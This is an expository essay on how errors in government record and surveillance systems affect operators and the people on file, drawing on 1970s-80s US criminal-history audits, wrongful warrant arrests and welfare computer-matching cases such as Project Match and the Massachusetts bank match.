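# Errors in surveillance and decision systems, and whether they limit power

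## What it means for a record system to work, and why early forecasts assumed it

A record system is a set of files on people that an organisation consults when it decides how to treat them, such as whether to lend them money, pay them a benefit, let them board an aircraft or arrest them. It becomes a surveillance system when the organisation also uses the files to identify people who have broken its rules, or who might, and to act against them. Clerks ran such systems on paper long before computers, and the files contained mistakes then as they do now. Writers who warned that computers would give governments control over whole populations mostly did not address whether frequent mistakes would reduce the operator's power or only leave the people it watches less protected.

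### The data bank and its critics

In 1965 American social scientists recommended that the federal government set up a national data center. *Statistical Déjà Vu* (Kraus, 2013) recounts that they wanted to store the statistical agencies' data in one place and open it to researchers. The press described a larger project, which Time's *In Defense of Privacy* presented as a plan to computerise "all the known facts" about every US citizen. Congressional opposition and public anger stopped the proposal, but the fear outlasted it and, according to The Hedgehog Review's *Too Much Information* (2015), became attached to the phrase "data bank".

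The best-known versions of this fear came from two law professors, Alan Westin of Columbia University and Arthur Miller of the University of Michigan. Westin published *Privacy and Freedom* in 1967. Westin (2003), in *Social and Political Dimensions of Privacy*, drew on that book and treated privacy as a claim over information about oneself, including when others obtain it and what they do with it. Miller was more alarmed. Miller (1969), in *Personal Privacy in the Computer Age*, saw the computer as the centre of a new communications medium that would one day span the globe, rather than just an indexing machine. Miller's *Federal Data Banks and the Bill of Rights*, a statement to a Senate subcommittee in February 1971, listed the records that people already created by filing a tax return, booking a hotel room or renting a car. Miller argued that technology could centralise and evaluate these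 entries however many there were, and that unregulated federal agencies were heading towards a "dossier dictatorship".

The forecast assumed, though its supporters rarely said so, that a computer holding many entries about a person can assemble them into a true picture of that person. The critics knew that records contained errors. Miller told the senators that arrest records were notoriously misleading, since many people whom the police arrest are never prosecuted, and repeated an FBI spokesman's admission that the bureau had no plans to improve the accuracy of the data in its national network. But he counted bad data as a further danger to citizens, not as a weakness in the dictatorship. *The Files*, a 1966 law-review article by Karst, had already distinguished the risk that a file might reach the wrong reader from the risk that it might be false, incomplete or misleading. Karst thought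 the law should treat the two separately. *Privacy and Computers* (1972), by a Canadian government task force of the Departments of Communications and Justice, credited computers with "almost infallible memory" and warned in the same passage that they could compound mistakes.

In *Private Lives and Public Surveillance* (1973), a study of police, licensing, social insurance and credit systems in Britain and the United States, the sociologist James Rule tried to compare systems' capacity for surveillance. Rule used four measures: how much the files hold and on how many people, how centralised the system is, how fast information moves through it, and at how many points it comes into contact with its subjects. None of the four covers accuracy, so a system can score high on all of them and still be wrong about a large share of the people in it. Its speed and reach then spread the mistakes further.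 Centralisation, which *Nineteen Eighty-Four* made a condition of total control, has become a less certain guide to surveillance capacity because computer networks also spread the work across many places, as *Situating Surveillance* points out. An operator who depends on scattered files has to join them correctly to produce a dossier.

### What computers had changed by 1972

From 1969 to 1972 Westin directed a study for the National Academy of Sciences, which he and the sociologist Michael Baker published as *Databanks in a Free Society* (1972). The study's staff visited 55 of the organisations most advanced in their use of computers, including the FBI's crime information center, the Social Security Administration and Bank of America. More than 1,500 organisations also answered a postal survey.

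Westin's summary in Computers and Automation (1973) contradicted most of the forecasts. In the overwhelming majority of the organisations visited, computers had not yet led to more intrusive collection, merged files or sharing with new recipients. The most sensitive material was still in paper folders. People's opportunities to inspect and challenge their records had not changed, and in some places they had none. Westin and Baker blamed the misunderstanding partly on managers who had exaggerated what their systems could do, and partly on commentators who had not checked how police, airline and charge-card systems actually ran. They thought the exaggeration was itself harmful, because people who believe they have already lost will not fight over where to set the limits.

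Computers did, however, let many organisations keep more complete and up-to-date records, answer inquiries faster and exchange far more data with their existing partners. Westin and Baker concluded that "computers arrived to augment the power of organizations" when many Americans distrusted those organisations. In their account, the added power came from ordinary gains in efficiency, including better records, and did not require a total dossier.

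The study could not establish how much better the records were, because site visits, interviews and survey replies can show what an organisation's rules are but not what share of its entries is wrong. Six years later, the Office of Technology Assessment's *A Preliminary Assessment of the National Crime Information Center* (1978), a planning study for Congress, still found very little information on the quality of criminal histories, which audits had only begun to examine. The office's staff accepted that computers remove certain errors of manual filing, but added that computers also lead people to consult records more often, which increases the harm a remaining error can do.

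### Terms for error

Privacy laws of the 1970s began to require accuracy, and EDP Analyzer's *Integrity and Security of Personal Data* (1976) warned computer managers that this requirement would be harder to meet than it looked. One reason is that a record can mislead without containing a false statement. *Data quality* is the extent to which records are accurate, complete, current and unambiguous for the decision someone uses them to make. An address book with the wrong house number is inaccurate. A school report that lists the exam a pupil failed in June, but not the resit the pupil passed in September, is incomplete, even though every line is true. A friend's old telephone number is not current. A diary entry for "03/04" is ambiguous, because an American reads it as 4 March and a Briton as 3 April.

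The Office of Technology Assessment judged criminal histories by how complete, accurate and up to date they were. Miller gave a reason to consider ambiguity as well when he called information "chameleon-like", meaning that data from one setting can take on an entirely different meaning in another. The quality of a record therefore depends on its use. A register of car owners may be good enough for sending tax reminders but inadequate for proving who was driving.

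A system that searches for people can make two kinds of error. A *false positive* is a person whom the system flags but who does not have the property it searches for. A *false negative* is a person who has the property but whom the system misses. A smoke alarm gives a false positive when it sounds over burnt toast and a false negative when it misses a smouldering sofa. The *base rate* is the share of the searched population that has the property, and *precision* is the share of flagged people who have it. For the alarm, the base rate is the very small share of evenings with a fire in the house, and precision is the share of its soundings that meant a fire.

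A system that draws on several files has to work out which records belong to the same person before it can flag anyone. This is called *record linkage*. A receptionist does it when matching "Liz Brown" in the appointments book to "Elizabeth Browne" in the patient files. A wrong decision gives one person another's history, or splits one person's history in two. *Information Processing, Context and Privacy* describes a familiar case, in which a lender refuses someone credit because a person with a similar name, or a previous occupier of the same address, once defaulted. The record of the default may be accurate even though it is about someone else.

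*Redress* is the means by which a person can learn of an error, contest it and have its effects undone. A diner gets redress by reading the bill, pointing out a dish that never came and getting the money back. Miller called the right to seek redress "hollow indeed" for people in data banks, because many would never learn how circulating data affected their lives. American law in the 1960s offered little help to those who did find out. Karst explained that courts generally protected someone who passed a false report to a prospective lender or employer, unless that person meant harm, knew the report was false or was reckless about whether it was true.

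### A search of ten million people

Suppose a government searches the records of 10 million people for 1,000 targets, so the base rate is 0.01%. It uses a good system, which catches 99% of the targets and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else.

Of the 1,000 targets, the system flags 990 and misses 10. It also wrongly flags 0.1% of the 9,999,000 people who are not targets, which is 9,999 people. Its precision is therefore 990 divided by 10,989, or about 9%, meaning that roughly ten of every eleven people it flags are not targets.

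In general, if *b* is the base rate, *c* the share of targets that the system catches and *w* the share of other people whom it wrongly flags, then

precision = (*b* × *c*) / (*b* × *c* + (1 − *b*) × *w*).

When *b* is tiny, almost everyone is in the group that can only produce wrong flags, and even a very small *w* yields more of them than there are targets to find. Precision rises with the base rate, while the system itself stays exactly as it was:

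| Targets among 10 million | Base rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Targets missed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 990 | 9,999 | 10 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 9,900 | 9,990 | 100 | 50% |
| 100,000 | 1% | 99,000 | 9,900 | 1,000 | 91% |

The number of wrongly flagged people hardly changes. They make up a smaller share of a longer list, which helps the operator but not them. An operator can also raise the base rate by searching fewer people. If other evidence narrows the search to 100,000 people, including all 1,000 targets, the same system flags 990 targets and 99 others, and precision is again 91%.

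Real operators seldom have such complete figures. They can estimate precision by following up the flags, but to find false negatives they must also check a sample of the people the system did not flag. Wrong flags also tend to fall on the same people repeatedly, because someone whose name resembles a target's is likely to come up in every search.

Whether 9% is a bad result depends on what happens after the flag. If an investigator spends ten hours on each flag, the operator uses about 110,000 hours and wastes 100,000 of them. But an investigator who picked people at random would find one target in 10,000, while one working from the list would find one in eleven, about 900 times the rate. If the flag by itself stops a payment or cancels a ticket, the mistakes harm the 9,999 people wrongly flagged but may have almost no effect on the operator.

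### Two claims about error and power

Some writers have argued that errors limit control. An operator has to find the right people to act against them, and a system full of mistakes takes up staff time, misses targets and leads officials to distrust it. *Information Systems in Management Science*, a 1971 article, records an early form of the idea, that there would be too much data to manage and this would protect the individual. The writer reconsidered after reading Miller. Decades later, an openDemocracy article on mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency called bureaucracy "the citizen's best bulwark against intrusion" and argued that automation was weakening it. If bad records hold an agency back, reformers who campaign to correct them protect the people in the files but also make the agency stronger.

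The rival claim is that error leaves power intact or adds to it. Power here means the ability to impose consequences, which can follow from a flag whether or not the flag is right. How much errors hurt an agency then depends largely on who bears the *burden of proof*, the duty to show that a claim is true. An agency that bears it loses time and cases through its mistakes, but loses little if it can pass the burden to the person flagged, who may have neither the documents nor the money to answer. Gandy (1989) described computers and fast networks as adding to the advantage that bureaucracies already had over individuals, with a legal system unfit to control them. A 1973 report on computer records from the US health department (now HHS) warned that some systems might turn out to be "oversimplified solutions to complex problems" and that these would have victims.

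Errors might even add to power by making people afraid. The Canadian task force of the Department of Communications/Department of Justice expected people to conform because they knew that a file on them existed but not what was in it, and quoted Westin's prediction that they would increasingly behave "for the record". The file would not have to be correct to have this effect. Westin and Baker similarly warned in Computers and Automation that citizens who cannot see the records behind a decision are left with "feelings of powerlessness and the conviction that government authority is fundamentally arbitrary".

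Fear can still give people a reason to obey when a system has low precision. In the hypothetical search above, most of the people flagged are not targets, but a target has a 99% chance of being flagged and anyone else has a 0.1% chance, so staying out of the target group greatly reduces a person's risk. People would lose this reason to obey if the system punished the obedient as often as the disobedient, but low precision alone does not mean that it does.

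If error limits control, we would expect agencies with bad records to lose cases, waste staff time and eventually repair or abandon the system. If it does not, we would expect them to keep using a system they know is faulty, while the people it flags are harmed by its errors. The operator's purpose also matters. A police force hunting one fugitive needs the right person, but an agency that wants to spend less on benefits may save money by wrongly refusing a claim.

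## US criminal-history records, from the audits of the 1970s and 1980s to today

An American criminal-history record, or *rap sheet*, lists a person's arrests and should give the *disposition*, or outcome, of each one, such as dismissal, acquittal or conviction. Police use rap sheets to look for suspects, prosecutors to choose charges, and judges to set bail or pass sentence. Employers and licensing boards use them too. In 1981 more than half of the requests to the FBI's main file came from outside the criminal justice system, according to the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) report *An Assessment of Alternatives for a National Computerized Criminal History System* (1982). OTA had found little information on the quality of these records four years earlier, but by 1982 auditors had compared thousands of entries with the court papers behind them. Those audits make it possible to examine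 how errors affected the people on file and the officials who relied on the records.

### How an arrest becomes a record

Police begin the record when they book someone, by taking the person's fingerprints on a card and adding a description and the charges. They send the card to a central state office, known as the state repository, to the FBI, or to both. Staff there compare the prints with those on file to see whether the person already has a record. The card cannot show the outcome, because the case has barely begun. Police may later release the person without charge, a prosecutor may drop or reduce the charges, and a court may dismiss the case, acquit or convict. Each time, someone has to send the repository another report, and its staff have to attach it to the right arrest.

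Many of these later reports never arrived. *Data Quality of Criminal History Records* (Belair 1985), a study for the US Bureau of Justice Statistics, explained that repositories seldom had the legal authority or the money to make courts, prosecutors and police report. Court clerks also had to match what a judge had said to a fixed list of legal outcomes, and sometimes chose the wrong one. Some arrests went unrecorded because the FBI rejected about 11% of the fingerprint cards it received, as the prints were too poor to classify, and police often failed to send better ones. A repository could therefore receive the outcome of an arrest it had no record of.

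The FBI ran two systems. Its Identification Division, or Ident, had collected fingerprint cards since 1924 and held them for 21 million people in its criminal file by 1981. It exchanged rap sheets with the states almost entirely by post. The National Crime Information Center (NCIC) was a computer network that police could search directly. Most of its traffic concerned "hot files" of wanted or missing people and stolen property, but from 1971 it also held computerised criminal histories. Only eight states kept histories there in the early 1980s, and the histories accounted for about 3.5% of the network's traffic. An error in the wanted-persons file can cause an arrest on the spot, whereas an error in a history can mislead an official deciding what to do with someone.

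The FBI was also testing an index that would show which state held a person's history. OTA reported that almost a third of the matches made by name alone in a 1982 trial were wrong. Such mistakes are called *linkage errors*. Fingerprint matching was much more reliable, but slow. In 1981, Ident took 25 to 27 working days on average to answer an inquiry, while a judge typically had to decide on bail within 36 to 72 hours of the arrest.

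### Counting the missing outcomes

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 1973 that state repositories received 52% of dispositions on average. The figure came from a 1970 survey of the states by the Law Enforcement Assistance Administration (LEAA), the federal agency that paid for many of their computers, so it reflects what the states believed about their own files. *Due Process Versus Data Processing* (Doernberg and Zeigler, 1980) reports from the same survey that the repository had fewer than 65% of the dispositions in 31 of 49 states and more than 90% in only seven.

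Doernberg and Zeigler, lawyers at the Legal Aid Society in New York City, were suing the state's criminal-records repository, the Division of Criminal Justice Services, over the rap sheets that judges used against their clients. To measure the sheets' accuracy, their team copied 793 of them over 15 evenings in February and March 1977 from the night sessions of the Manhattan Criminal Court, where people who had just been arrested came before a judge. The team listed all 2,741 New York arrests since the start of 1973 that appeared on the sheets and looked up the cases in the court's files.

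The team could establish the outcome of 2,210 of these arrests. The rap sheets gave a complete and correct disposition for only 27% of them and no disposition for 1,012, or 46%. The remaining 27% had an entry that was incomplete, wrong or ambiguous, such as a guilty plea to "combined charges" when the defendant had admitted only one. Belair puts the inaccurate and ambiguous entries together at about 19% of the total.

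The auditors were trying to win a lawsuit, and their sample was not drawn randomly from the state's files. But they left out pending cases, and they saw no reason why a new arrest at night should affect how well the state had recorded the person's earlier arrest. Slow reporting does not explain the gaps either, since even for cases that courts had decided in 1973 and 1974, only 44% of the entries were complete and correct. State officials, however, estimated that they reported 75% of dispositions, and the division's commissioner testified that staff had told him inaccuracies occurred in fewer than 2% of cases.

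A 1980 audit found that the division was receiving 80% of dispositions for arrests in New York City, where courts reported by computer terminal, and 61% of those from areas that reported by post. This suggests an improvement, though the division could receive a disposition and still record it incompletely or incorrectly.

OTA measured state records differently from federal ones, relying mostly on questionnaires. On average, the states said that 65% of dispositions were reported in 1979 and 66% in 1982. The rates varied widely, and eight states put their own below 25%. The evidence for these figures was weak, because only 13 of 49 states had ever audited the quality of their records.

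To check the FBI's files, researchers drew 400 rap sheets from Ident's outgoing mail in the summer of 1979 and another 400 from NCIC's log of recently sent histories. They picked one recent arrest from each and asked the local district attorney what had happened in the case. Among the arrests they could verify, about 30% of Ident's and 27% of NCIC's lacked an outcome that had occurred. About a fifth in each file disagreed with local records on the charge, the outcome or the sentence. The margin of error was plus or minus six percentage points. The sample represents records that officials were receiving, which may differ from unused records in the files.

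Kenneth Laudon, a contractor on that study, reported a much worse total in *Data quality and due process in large interorganizational record systems*, a 1986 article about systems that independent organisations share. Laudon found some defect in more than half of the FBI's criminal histories. The two sets of figures are compatible, because OTA gave a separate figure for each kind of fault, whereas Laudon counted records with a fault of any kind. If few NCIC entries were both incomplete and inaccurate, the 27% and the 20% add up to nearly half, and ambiguous entries would raise the total further. Laudon's book *Dossier Society*, also from 1986, used the national criminal-history system as its main case and treated the system's design as a choice between values as well as a technical one.

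The largest count came from Illinois, where auditors searched all 1,236,807 arrests in the state's computerised file and found that 58.5% had no disposition from either a prosecutor or a court (Illinois Criminal Justice Information Authority, *Annual Audit Report for 1982-1983*, 1983). Some of those cases were still open, since 73% of the arrests from 1982 had no outcome recorded by February 1983. But 59% of the arrests from 1979 also had none, and most of those cases should have ended long before.

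The auditors estimated that police had not told the repository about as many as 30,000 people they released without charge, and that prosecutors had not reported as many as 75,000 felony cases they declined to file. Together these would explain about 15% of the missing outcomes. Staff had some of the other missing outcomes but could not record them, because the software did not accept a court's decision until the prosecutor's decision was in the file.

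The same auditors found far fewer errors in the entries that did exist. They compared the histories of 400 people, with 1,776 arrests, against paper documents and estimated that 18.6% of entries contained an inaccuracy. Most of these involved one field, the legal class of the offence, which staff had stopped filling in for a time. Without that field, the rate fell to 3.3%. Court information appeared to be wrong in only 0.7% of arrests, but this understates the error rate, because almost two-thirds of the arrests had no court information and many of the others had no document to check it against. The 12 errors come to about 4% of the 297 court entries that the auditors could check.

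The Illinois file listed 1,919 people as seven feet tall or more because clerks often miscopied heights from older arrest cards. The cards gave height in inches, and clerks would write 72 inches, which is six feet, as 7 feet 2.

### Who lost by a missing outcome

Blank entries made work harder for prosecutors and judges. Belair described special programmes for prosecuting violent and career criminals, which depended on knowing who had earlier convictions. Some states also required judges to consider earlier convictions and lengthen certain sentences. When a defendant's rap sheet was missing the outcome of a case, the prosecutor had to spend time getting it from a court or do without it.

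The Illinois auditors also found that 42 of 246 prisoners with a computerised rap sheet had no outcome entered for the offence that had put them in prison. They estimated that 17,400 records, about 1.5% of the file, had an identification error serious enough that a police search for the person would not return the record. These false negatives hindered the police.

New York State had mostly lost information that it could have used against people. Of the 1,012 blank entries, 727 were for cases that had ended in a conviction or a finding against a youthful offender. Few prosecutors suspected this. In Doernberg and Zeigler's national survey of prosecutors' offices, 32% of those with an opinion thought the missing outcomes were more often dismissals or acquittals, and 62% thought there was no difference.

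A blank entry could still seriously harm a defendant. The other 285 blanks were for cases that had ended in the defendant's favour, but a judge reading the rap sheet could not see that. When courts did convict, it was usually for a less serious offence than the arrest charge. Of the 168 arrests the New York team found for a class C felony, the middle of the state's five grades, 47% ended without a conviction, 48% ended in a conviction for a misdemeanour or a minor violation, and only 1% ended in a conviction for a class C felony. A rap sheet that showed only the arrest made most of these people's records look far more serious than the court outcomes justified.

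Doernberg and Zeigler argued that officials treated arrests on unproved charges as signs of guilt, so people with defective rap sheets faced higher bail, harsher prosecution and longer sentences. According to OTA, the federal court in their lawsuit, *Tatum v. Rogers*, found in 1979 that officials had violated rights by using arrest entries without the available case outcomes in decisions such as setting bail.

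The police had less reason to mind missing dispositions, because they could use arrest records without knowing how the cases ended. In September 1984, 31 specialists in criminal records met for a discussion that Belair summarises, and one of them remarked that "the cop on the street doesn't care about dispositions", but about arrests. This was one insider's impression, at a meeting where most participants managed record systems, but it agrees with what is known about how police used the records. Officers checked them when deciding whether to question someone, which photographs to show a witness and whether to make an arrest. In January 1980 New York City's police announced a programme to watch people with long arrest records, in the hope of catching them during a crime.

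Others at the 1984 meeting also said that an arrest without an outcome at least gives an official something to follow up. OTA reported that police and prosecutors found incomplete records useful as pointers to better information elsewhere. So errors in this system limited officials' power when they needed proof of earlier convictions. When they only needed a reason to suspect someone, a file full of arrests without outcomes was nearly as useful as a complete one, and perhaps more useful, since a recorded acquittal might have ended the suspicion.

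Arrest entries without outcomes could also lead to someone losing or being refused a job. By 1981, 37 states allowed their repositories to give such entries to public bodies outside the criminal justice system, mostly for employment and licensing, and 27 states allowed their release to private organisations or individuals. Private background-check firms later became large users of criminal records.

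### Rules without penalties

In 1948 the Supreme Court ruled that a judge who relies on a false criminal record in sentencing violates the defendant's constitutional right to fair procedure, known as due process. In 1973 Congress required systems with LEAA funding to include dispositions "to the maximum extent feasible". LEAA's rules, which took effect in 1975, told states to add each disposition within 90 days and to audit their records. A state that did not comply could be fined up to $10,000 and lose federal money.

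In late 1977 the MITRE Corporation, a research contractor, visited 18 states for LEAA and judged that only two were in substantial compliance. Doernberg and Zeigler report that the Justice Department neither imposed fines nor cut off funds. It extended the deadlines for most of the rules and set no deadline for complete and accurate records.

The number of states with laws or regulations on record quality rose from 14 in 1974 to 49 by 1981, but Belair thought that most of these were too vague and their penalties not credible. Courts accepted that agencies had a duty to keep reasonably accurate records, but the subject of a record had to prove that an agency had breached it. Belair thought this burden of proof was so heavy that going to court was often not a realistic form of redress.

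### Arrests on bad warrants

Errors in the wanted-persons file could harm people more quickly. FBI audits in 1984 and 1985 indicated that the National Crime Information Center (NCIC) was sending out about 12,000 invalid or inaccurate reports a day. Officers therefore received false information routinely, though many of these reports would have had no consequence. The daily total does not show what share of all reports was wrong.

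Terry Dean Rogan, of Michigan, was one of the people harmed by such errors. A man who had escaped from prison in Alabama was using Rogan's name, and in 1982 the Los Angeles police obtained a warrant in that name on charges of robbery and murder. They entered it in NCIC without the physical details needed to tell the two men apart. Over the next two years, police in Michigan and Texas arrested the real Rogan at least four times, sometimes at gunpoint, and released him once they had established who he was. The warrant was re-entered after the first mistake was discovered, still without an adequate description.

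In 1987 a federal court held the city of Los Angeles liable for violating Rogan's constitutional rights, because the city had not trained its officers to add such details or correct an entry. The city later paid him $55,000. Rogan obtained redress only after years of arrests, and he could show an unusually clear failure that the police had repeated after learning of it.

People whom police catch with something illegal during a mistaken arrest have done worse. Their usual remedy is the *exclusionary rule*, under which a court refuses to hear evidence that police obtained through an unlawful search or arrest. In *Arizona v. Evans* (1995), Phoenix police had stopped Isaac Evans for a traffic offence, arrested him because their computer showed a warrant, and found marijuana. A court had cancelled the warrant 17 days earlier, but court staff had apparently not told the police. The Supreme Court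 allowed the evidence, reasoning that the rule exists to deter police misconduct and that throwing out evidence would do little to change how court clerks behave.

*Herring v. United States* (2009) extended this to errors by police staff. An investigator in Alabama checked for warrants against Bennie Dean Herring, and a neighbouring county's sheriff's office reported one from its database. Within about 15 minutes, a clerk there discovered that the warrant was no longer valid and that someone had failed to update the computer five months before. By then officers had arrested Herring and found drugs and a pistol. The Supreme Court ruled five to four that the evidence could be used. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that isolated negligence not closely connected to the arrest did not justify excluding it.

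The dissenters, led by Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, argued that the threat of losing evidence gives police a reason to keep their databases accurate. Roberts's opinion still allows courts to exclude evidence if police have been reckless in keeping a warrant system or have knowingly made false entries, and in some circumstances if their negligence is recurring or systemic. But to show this, a defendant needs evidence about a database that the police control.

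These two cases suggest that errors do not always weaken the operator. If the databases had been correct, the police would have had no warrant to arrest either man. Because of the errors, they arrested and searched both men and found evidence they could use in court. The cases do not show that police benefit from bad warrant files in general, since officers also waste time on people like Rogan. But the courts have removed much of the harm that an occasional mistake would otherwise do to a prosecution.

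The Privacy Act of 1974 requires federal agencies to keep the records they use for decisions about people as accurate, relevant, timely and complete as fairness demands. In March 2003 the Justice Department exempted NCIC from this requirement. It argued that investigators cannot know which information is accurate or complete when they collect it, and that details that seem unimportant may matter later. This argument is reasonable for tips and leads in an open investigation, but much weaker for arrest warrants and court verdicts, because someone can check those entries against a document. The FBI kept its own procedures for validating entries, but people harmed by a bad record lost a legal standard they might have invoked.

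### Completeness since the 1980s

Computers helped states collect dispositions. According to OTA, states with a computerised file or index received about 71% of dispositions on average in 1979, compared with 50% in states with paper files. Computers probably do not explain the whole difference, because the states that invested early may also have been better organised.

Later progress was slower than this comparison suggested. In a 2015 report on background checks for employment, GAO, now called the Government Accountability Office, found that 20 states had final dispositions for more than three-quarters of their arrest records in 2012, up from 16 in 2006. In OTA's surveys three decades earlier, 22 states had claimed a rate above 75%. The measures differ because the older surveys asked what share of outcomes reached the repository, while the later figures describe the arrests on file, including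 old ones whose outcomes were never added. Still, the number of states with fairly complete files had not clearly grown, despite several decades of warnings and the fact that almost all states had computers by then. Police, courts and employers kept using the records throughout this period.

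## Computer matching of welfare rolls, 1977 to 1993

Police and judges consulted criminal histories one person at a time, whereas *computer matching* compares two whole sets of records to find people who appear in both or whose entries conflict. From 1977, American officials used it mostly to look for welfare recipients with undeclared wages, savings or second benefits. According to GAO's 1985 report *Eligibility Verification And Privacy In Federal Benefit Programs*, weak eligibility checks contributed to several billion dollars of erroneous payments a year. But a match searches the records of everyone in a programme, most of whom nobody suspects, and a mistake can lead an official to stop a payment that someone may be living on.

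### From two tapes to a decision

The Office of Technology Assessment's *Electronic Record Systems and Individual Privacy* (1986) describes how matching worked. An agency obtained two files, usually on magnetic tape, such as a state's list of welfare recipients and the federal payroll. Programmers put the entries into the same format and chose a key, a field that should identify the same person in both files. This was usually the Social Security number, sometimes with the first few letters of the surname. The computer listed every pair of entries with the same key, called a *raw hit*. Staff then checked by hand whether the two entries concerned one person and whether that person had broken a rule. They could then cut or end the benefit, demand repayment or send the case to a prosecutor.

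Social Security numbers have no check digit to expose typing errors, so a mistyped digit can turn one person's number into another's. The match then links the records of two different people, and it may also miss a real overlap that the correct number would have shown. The Social Security Administration wrote a program to screen out inaccurate numbers before a match. This kind of program can catch unassigned numbers, but it can't catch a number that belongs to someone else unless it also compares names or dates of birth.

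Other hits flag people who have broken no rule, even though both files are accurate. Someone who leaves a government job in June and claims welfare in September appears on both lists for that year. A low-paid employee with children might be entitled to some help while still in the job. Savings held in trust for a funeral appear in a bank's records, but the benefit rules may ignore them.

### Project Match

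In 1977 Joseph Califano, the Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW), announced Project Match, the federal government's first major computer match. It compared federal payrolls with the rolls of Aid to Families with Dependent Children (AFDC), then the main cash benefit for poor families, to find government employees who were claiming AFDC fraudulently.

The Privacy Act of 1974 barred agencies from sharing personal information for a new purpose without the person's consent, unless this was a "routine use" compatible with the reason for collecting it. The general counsel of the Civil Service Commission, which held the personnel files, objected that the government had not collected them to detect welfare abuse and that nothing yet suggested any particular employee had broken the law. According to OTA, the commission still released its tapes, on the argument that HEW could have obtained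 the data under the Freedom of Information Act anyway, and the Defense Department declared a new routine use to release its own.

A pilot on HEW's 6,000 employees in Washington looked promising. Time reported 216 raw hits, including 77 people who were not entitled to any welfare and 39 who were receiving too much, so at least 54% of the hits involved a wrong payment. The first full local match, in the District of Columbia, then produced more than 1,700 raw hits. In *Project Match*, a Civil Service Commission memo to federal personnel directors, Jacobson (1977) warned that many of these employees would prove to be entitled to their benefits, and instructed that nobody name them or act against them before a thorough review. The memo's worksheet had fields for pay, working hours, and job start and end dates, which a reviewer would need to tell a harmless overlap from a breach of the rules.

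Clarke (1994), an Australian researcher who studied matching in both countries, traced what became of the national project's hits:

| Stage | Number | Share of raw hits |
|---|---|---|
| Raw hits | 33,000 | 100% |
| Left after screening | 7,100 | 22% |
| Investigated internally | 638 | 1.9% |
| Prosecuted | 55 | 0.17% |
| Convicted | about 35 | 0.11% |

The convictions were all for minor offences. Nobody went to prison, and the fines came to less than $10,000.

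These figures are not enough to calculate the project's precision. If all of the 7,100 had been ineligible, and nobody else had been, the precision of the raw hits would have been 22%, well below the pilot's. But HEW had found them only possibly ineligible, and according to OTA the project generated more information than officials could adequately follow up. The number of convictions understates the department's gains, because it could stop a wrong payment without a trial and many overpaid people would not have meant to cheat.

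The shortage of staff to check hits limited how many people HEW could pursue, but it did not discourage the department. Officials called the project a great success. Clarke thought this paradoxical given the project's measurable results, and saw the same paradox in later matches. The HEW Office of Inspector General conceded in its *Annual Report* (1979) that such projects needed "much patience", but it asked Congress to endorse regular matching of state welfare rolls against files of public employees, unemployment claims and deaths, and planned a Project Match II. In 1979 Congress required the states to match AFDC recipients against wage records.

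### Massachusetts and the bank accounts

Massachusetts had been in court over matching before its best-known failure. In April 1979, in *15,844 Welfare Recipients v. King*, federal judge Garrity issued a temporary order against a state fraud investigation that had begun with a computer match. The state later had to restore benefits to people it had cut off, because fraud investigators had acted as caseworkers or caseworkers as fraud investigators.

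In 1982 the state compared its welfare recipients with bank records. The match identified about 600 people whose accounts seemed to hold more than the rules allowed, and about 160 of them received notices that their benefits would end. More than 110 of those notices were based on mistakes, according to OTA, which took the figures from a 1985 Boston Globe article.

Raulinea Howard was one of the people the state wrongly cut off. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Dossier Society*, a 1986 article that shares its title with Laudon's book, the match appeared to show that Howard was hiding $11,000 in a bank account. Officials stopped her aid while they waited for an explanation. She knew nothing about the money and had to ask her social worker for the account number so she could look for it. After trying bank branches around Boston, she found the account in northern Massachusetts. It belonged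 to someone with a similar Social Security number.

Comparing names would probably have spared Howard, but it would not have helped the elderly recipients whose savings were held in trust for their burials. The bank had recorded their accounts correctly. The mistake was treating the balances as money they could live on, and no one could catch it without knowing what the accounts were for.

Allan Rodgers, who directed the Massachusetts Law Reform Institute and sued the state on behalf of recipients, told the Los Angeles Times that the computer had erred in 70% of the cases that led to terminations. The Globe's numbers agree with his (110 of 160, or 69%), but both may come from the same count, so they do not clearly confirm each other. Neither the newspaper nor OTA gives an estimate by the state. A Massachusetts official and Rodgers both took part in a workshop for OTA's study, so the state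 had an opportunity to dispute the figures, but this does not prove that it accepted them.

The closest thing to an official answer is the April 1985 settlement of *Lessard v. Atkins*, a lawsuit over the bank match. State officials agreed to use a second identifier alongside the Social Security number and to investigate hits more thoroughly. They could agree to this without admitting any particular error rate, but it suggests that they saw weaknesses worth fixing in both the matching and the investigations.

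Rodgers's suit over the errors won back many people's benefits, so Massachusetts lost some of the savings it had expected. The state kept its power to match, and in 1986 it was still one of at least two states whose laws let the welfare programme search the accounts of every bank customer in the state. The Supreme Court had ruled in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) that an agency must offer a hearing before it ends someone's welfare, but a hearing is of limited use to a person who has to explain an account she has never heard of. In practice the match had moved the burden of proof to Howard, who was much less able than the state to ask a bank whose account it was.

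### Shattuck and Kusserow

In June 1984 Communications of the ACM, a computing journal, printed opposing articles on matching by John Shattuck of the American Civil Liberties Union and Richard Kusserow, Inspector General of the Department of Health and Human Services, HEW's successor. Shattuck argued that matching turned the presumption of innocence into a presumption of guilt, because the government searched people's records without reason to suspect them and then expected those it flagged to clear themselves. Kusserow argued that matching saved public money and intruded less than human investigators did. In 1986 he told the Los Angeles Times that an investigator has to read whole files, including irrelevant personal ones, whereas a computer picks out only the entries with a potential problem.

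As Kusserow said, a match examines less of each person's life, but it covers far more people, most of whom would never have met an investigator. Agencies gave OTA record counts for only a fifth of the matches they reported, and those matches alone used more than 2 billion separate records. Westin rejected the comparison in the same newspaper article. He said he wanted to know who was looking at his file and why, whether it was the FBI's J. Edgar Hoover or an IBM machine, and this objection would apply even if every hit were correct.

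Shattuck's complaint about having to prove one's innocence depends more on accuracy, and on what an agency does before it acts. If staff confirm each hit with the employer or the bank, they take on most of the burden of proof. Kusserow's 1984 article argued that this was unnecessary for large matches, because officials could verify the process by analysing a sample of the hits, and then proceed cautiously where they had doubts about an individual. A sample can show that, say, 90% of the hits are right, but officials cannot use it to identify which hits outside the sample are wrong. They also would have had no obvious reason to doubt the hit on Howard.

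OTA's survey of federal agencies gives some idea of how often doubt would have been justified. The share of hits that agencies verified as accurate ranged from 0.1% to 100%. Some of the matches behind that range were:

| People the match looked for | Hits | Verified as accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department employees drawing unemployment benefit | 98 | about 10% |
| Federal employees and pensioners wrongly receiving veterans' compensation | 5,166 | about 23% |
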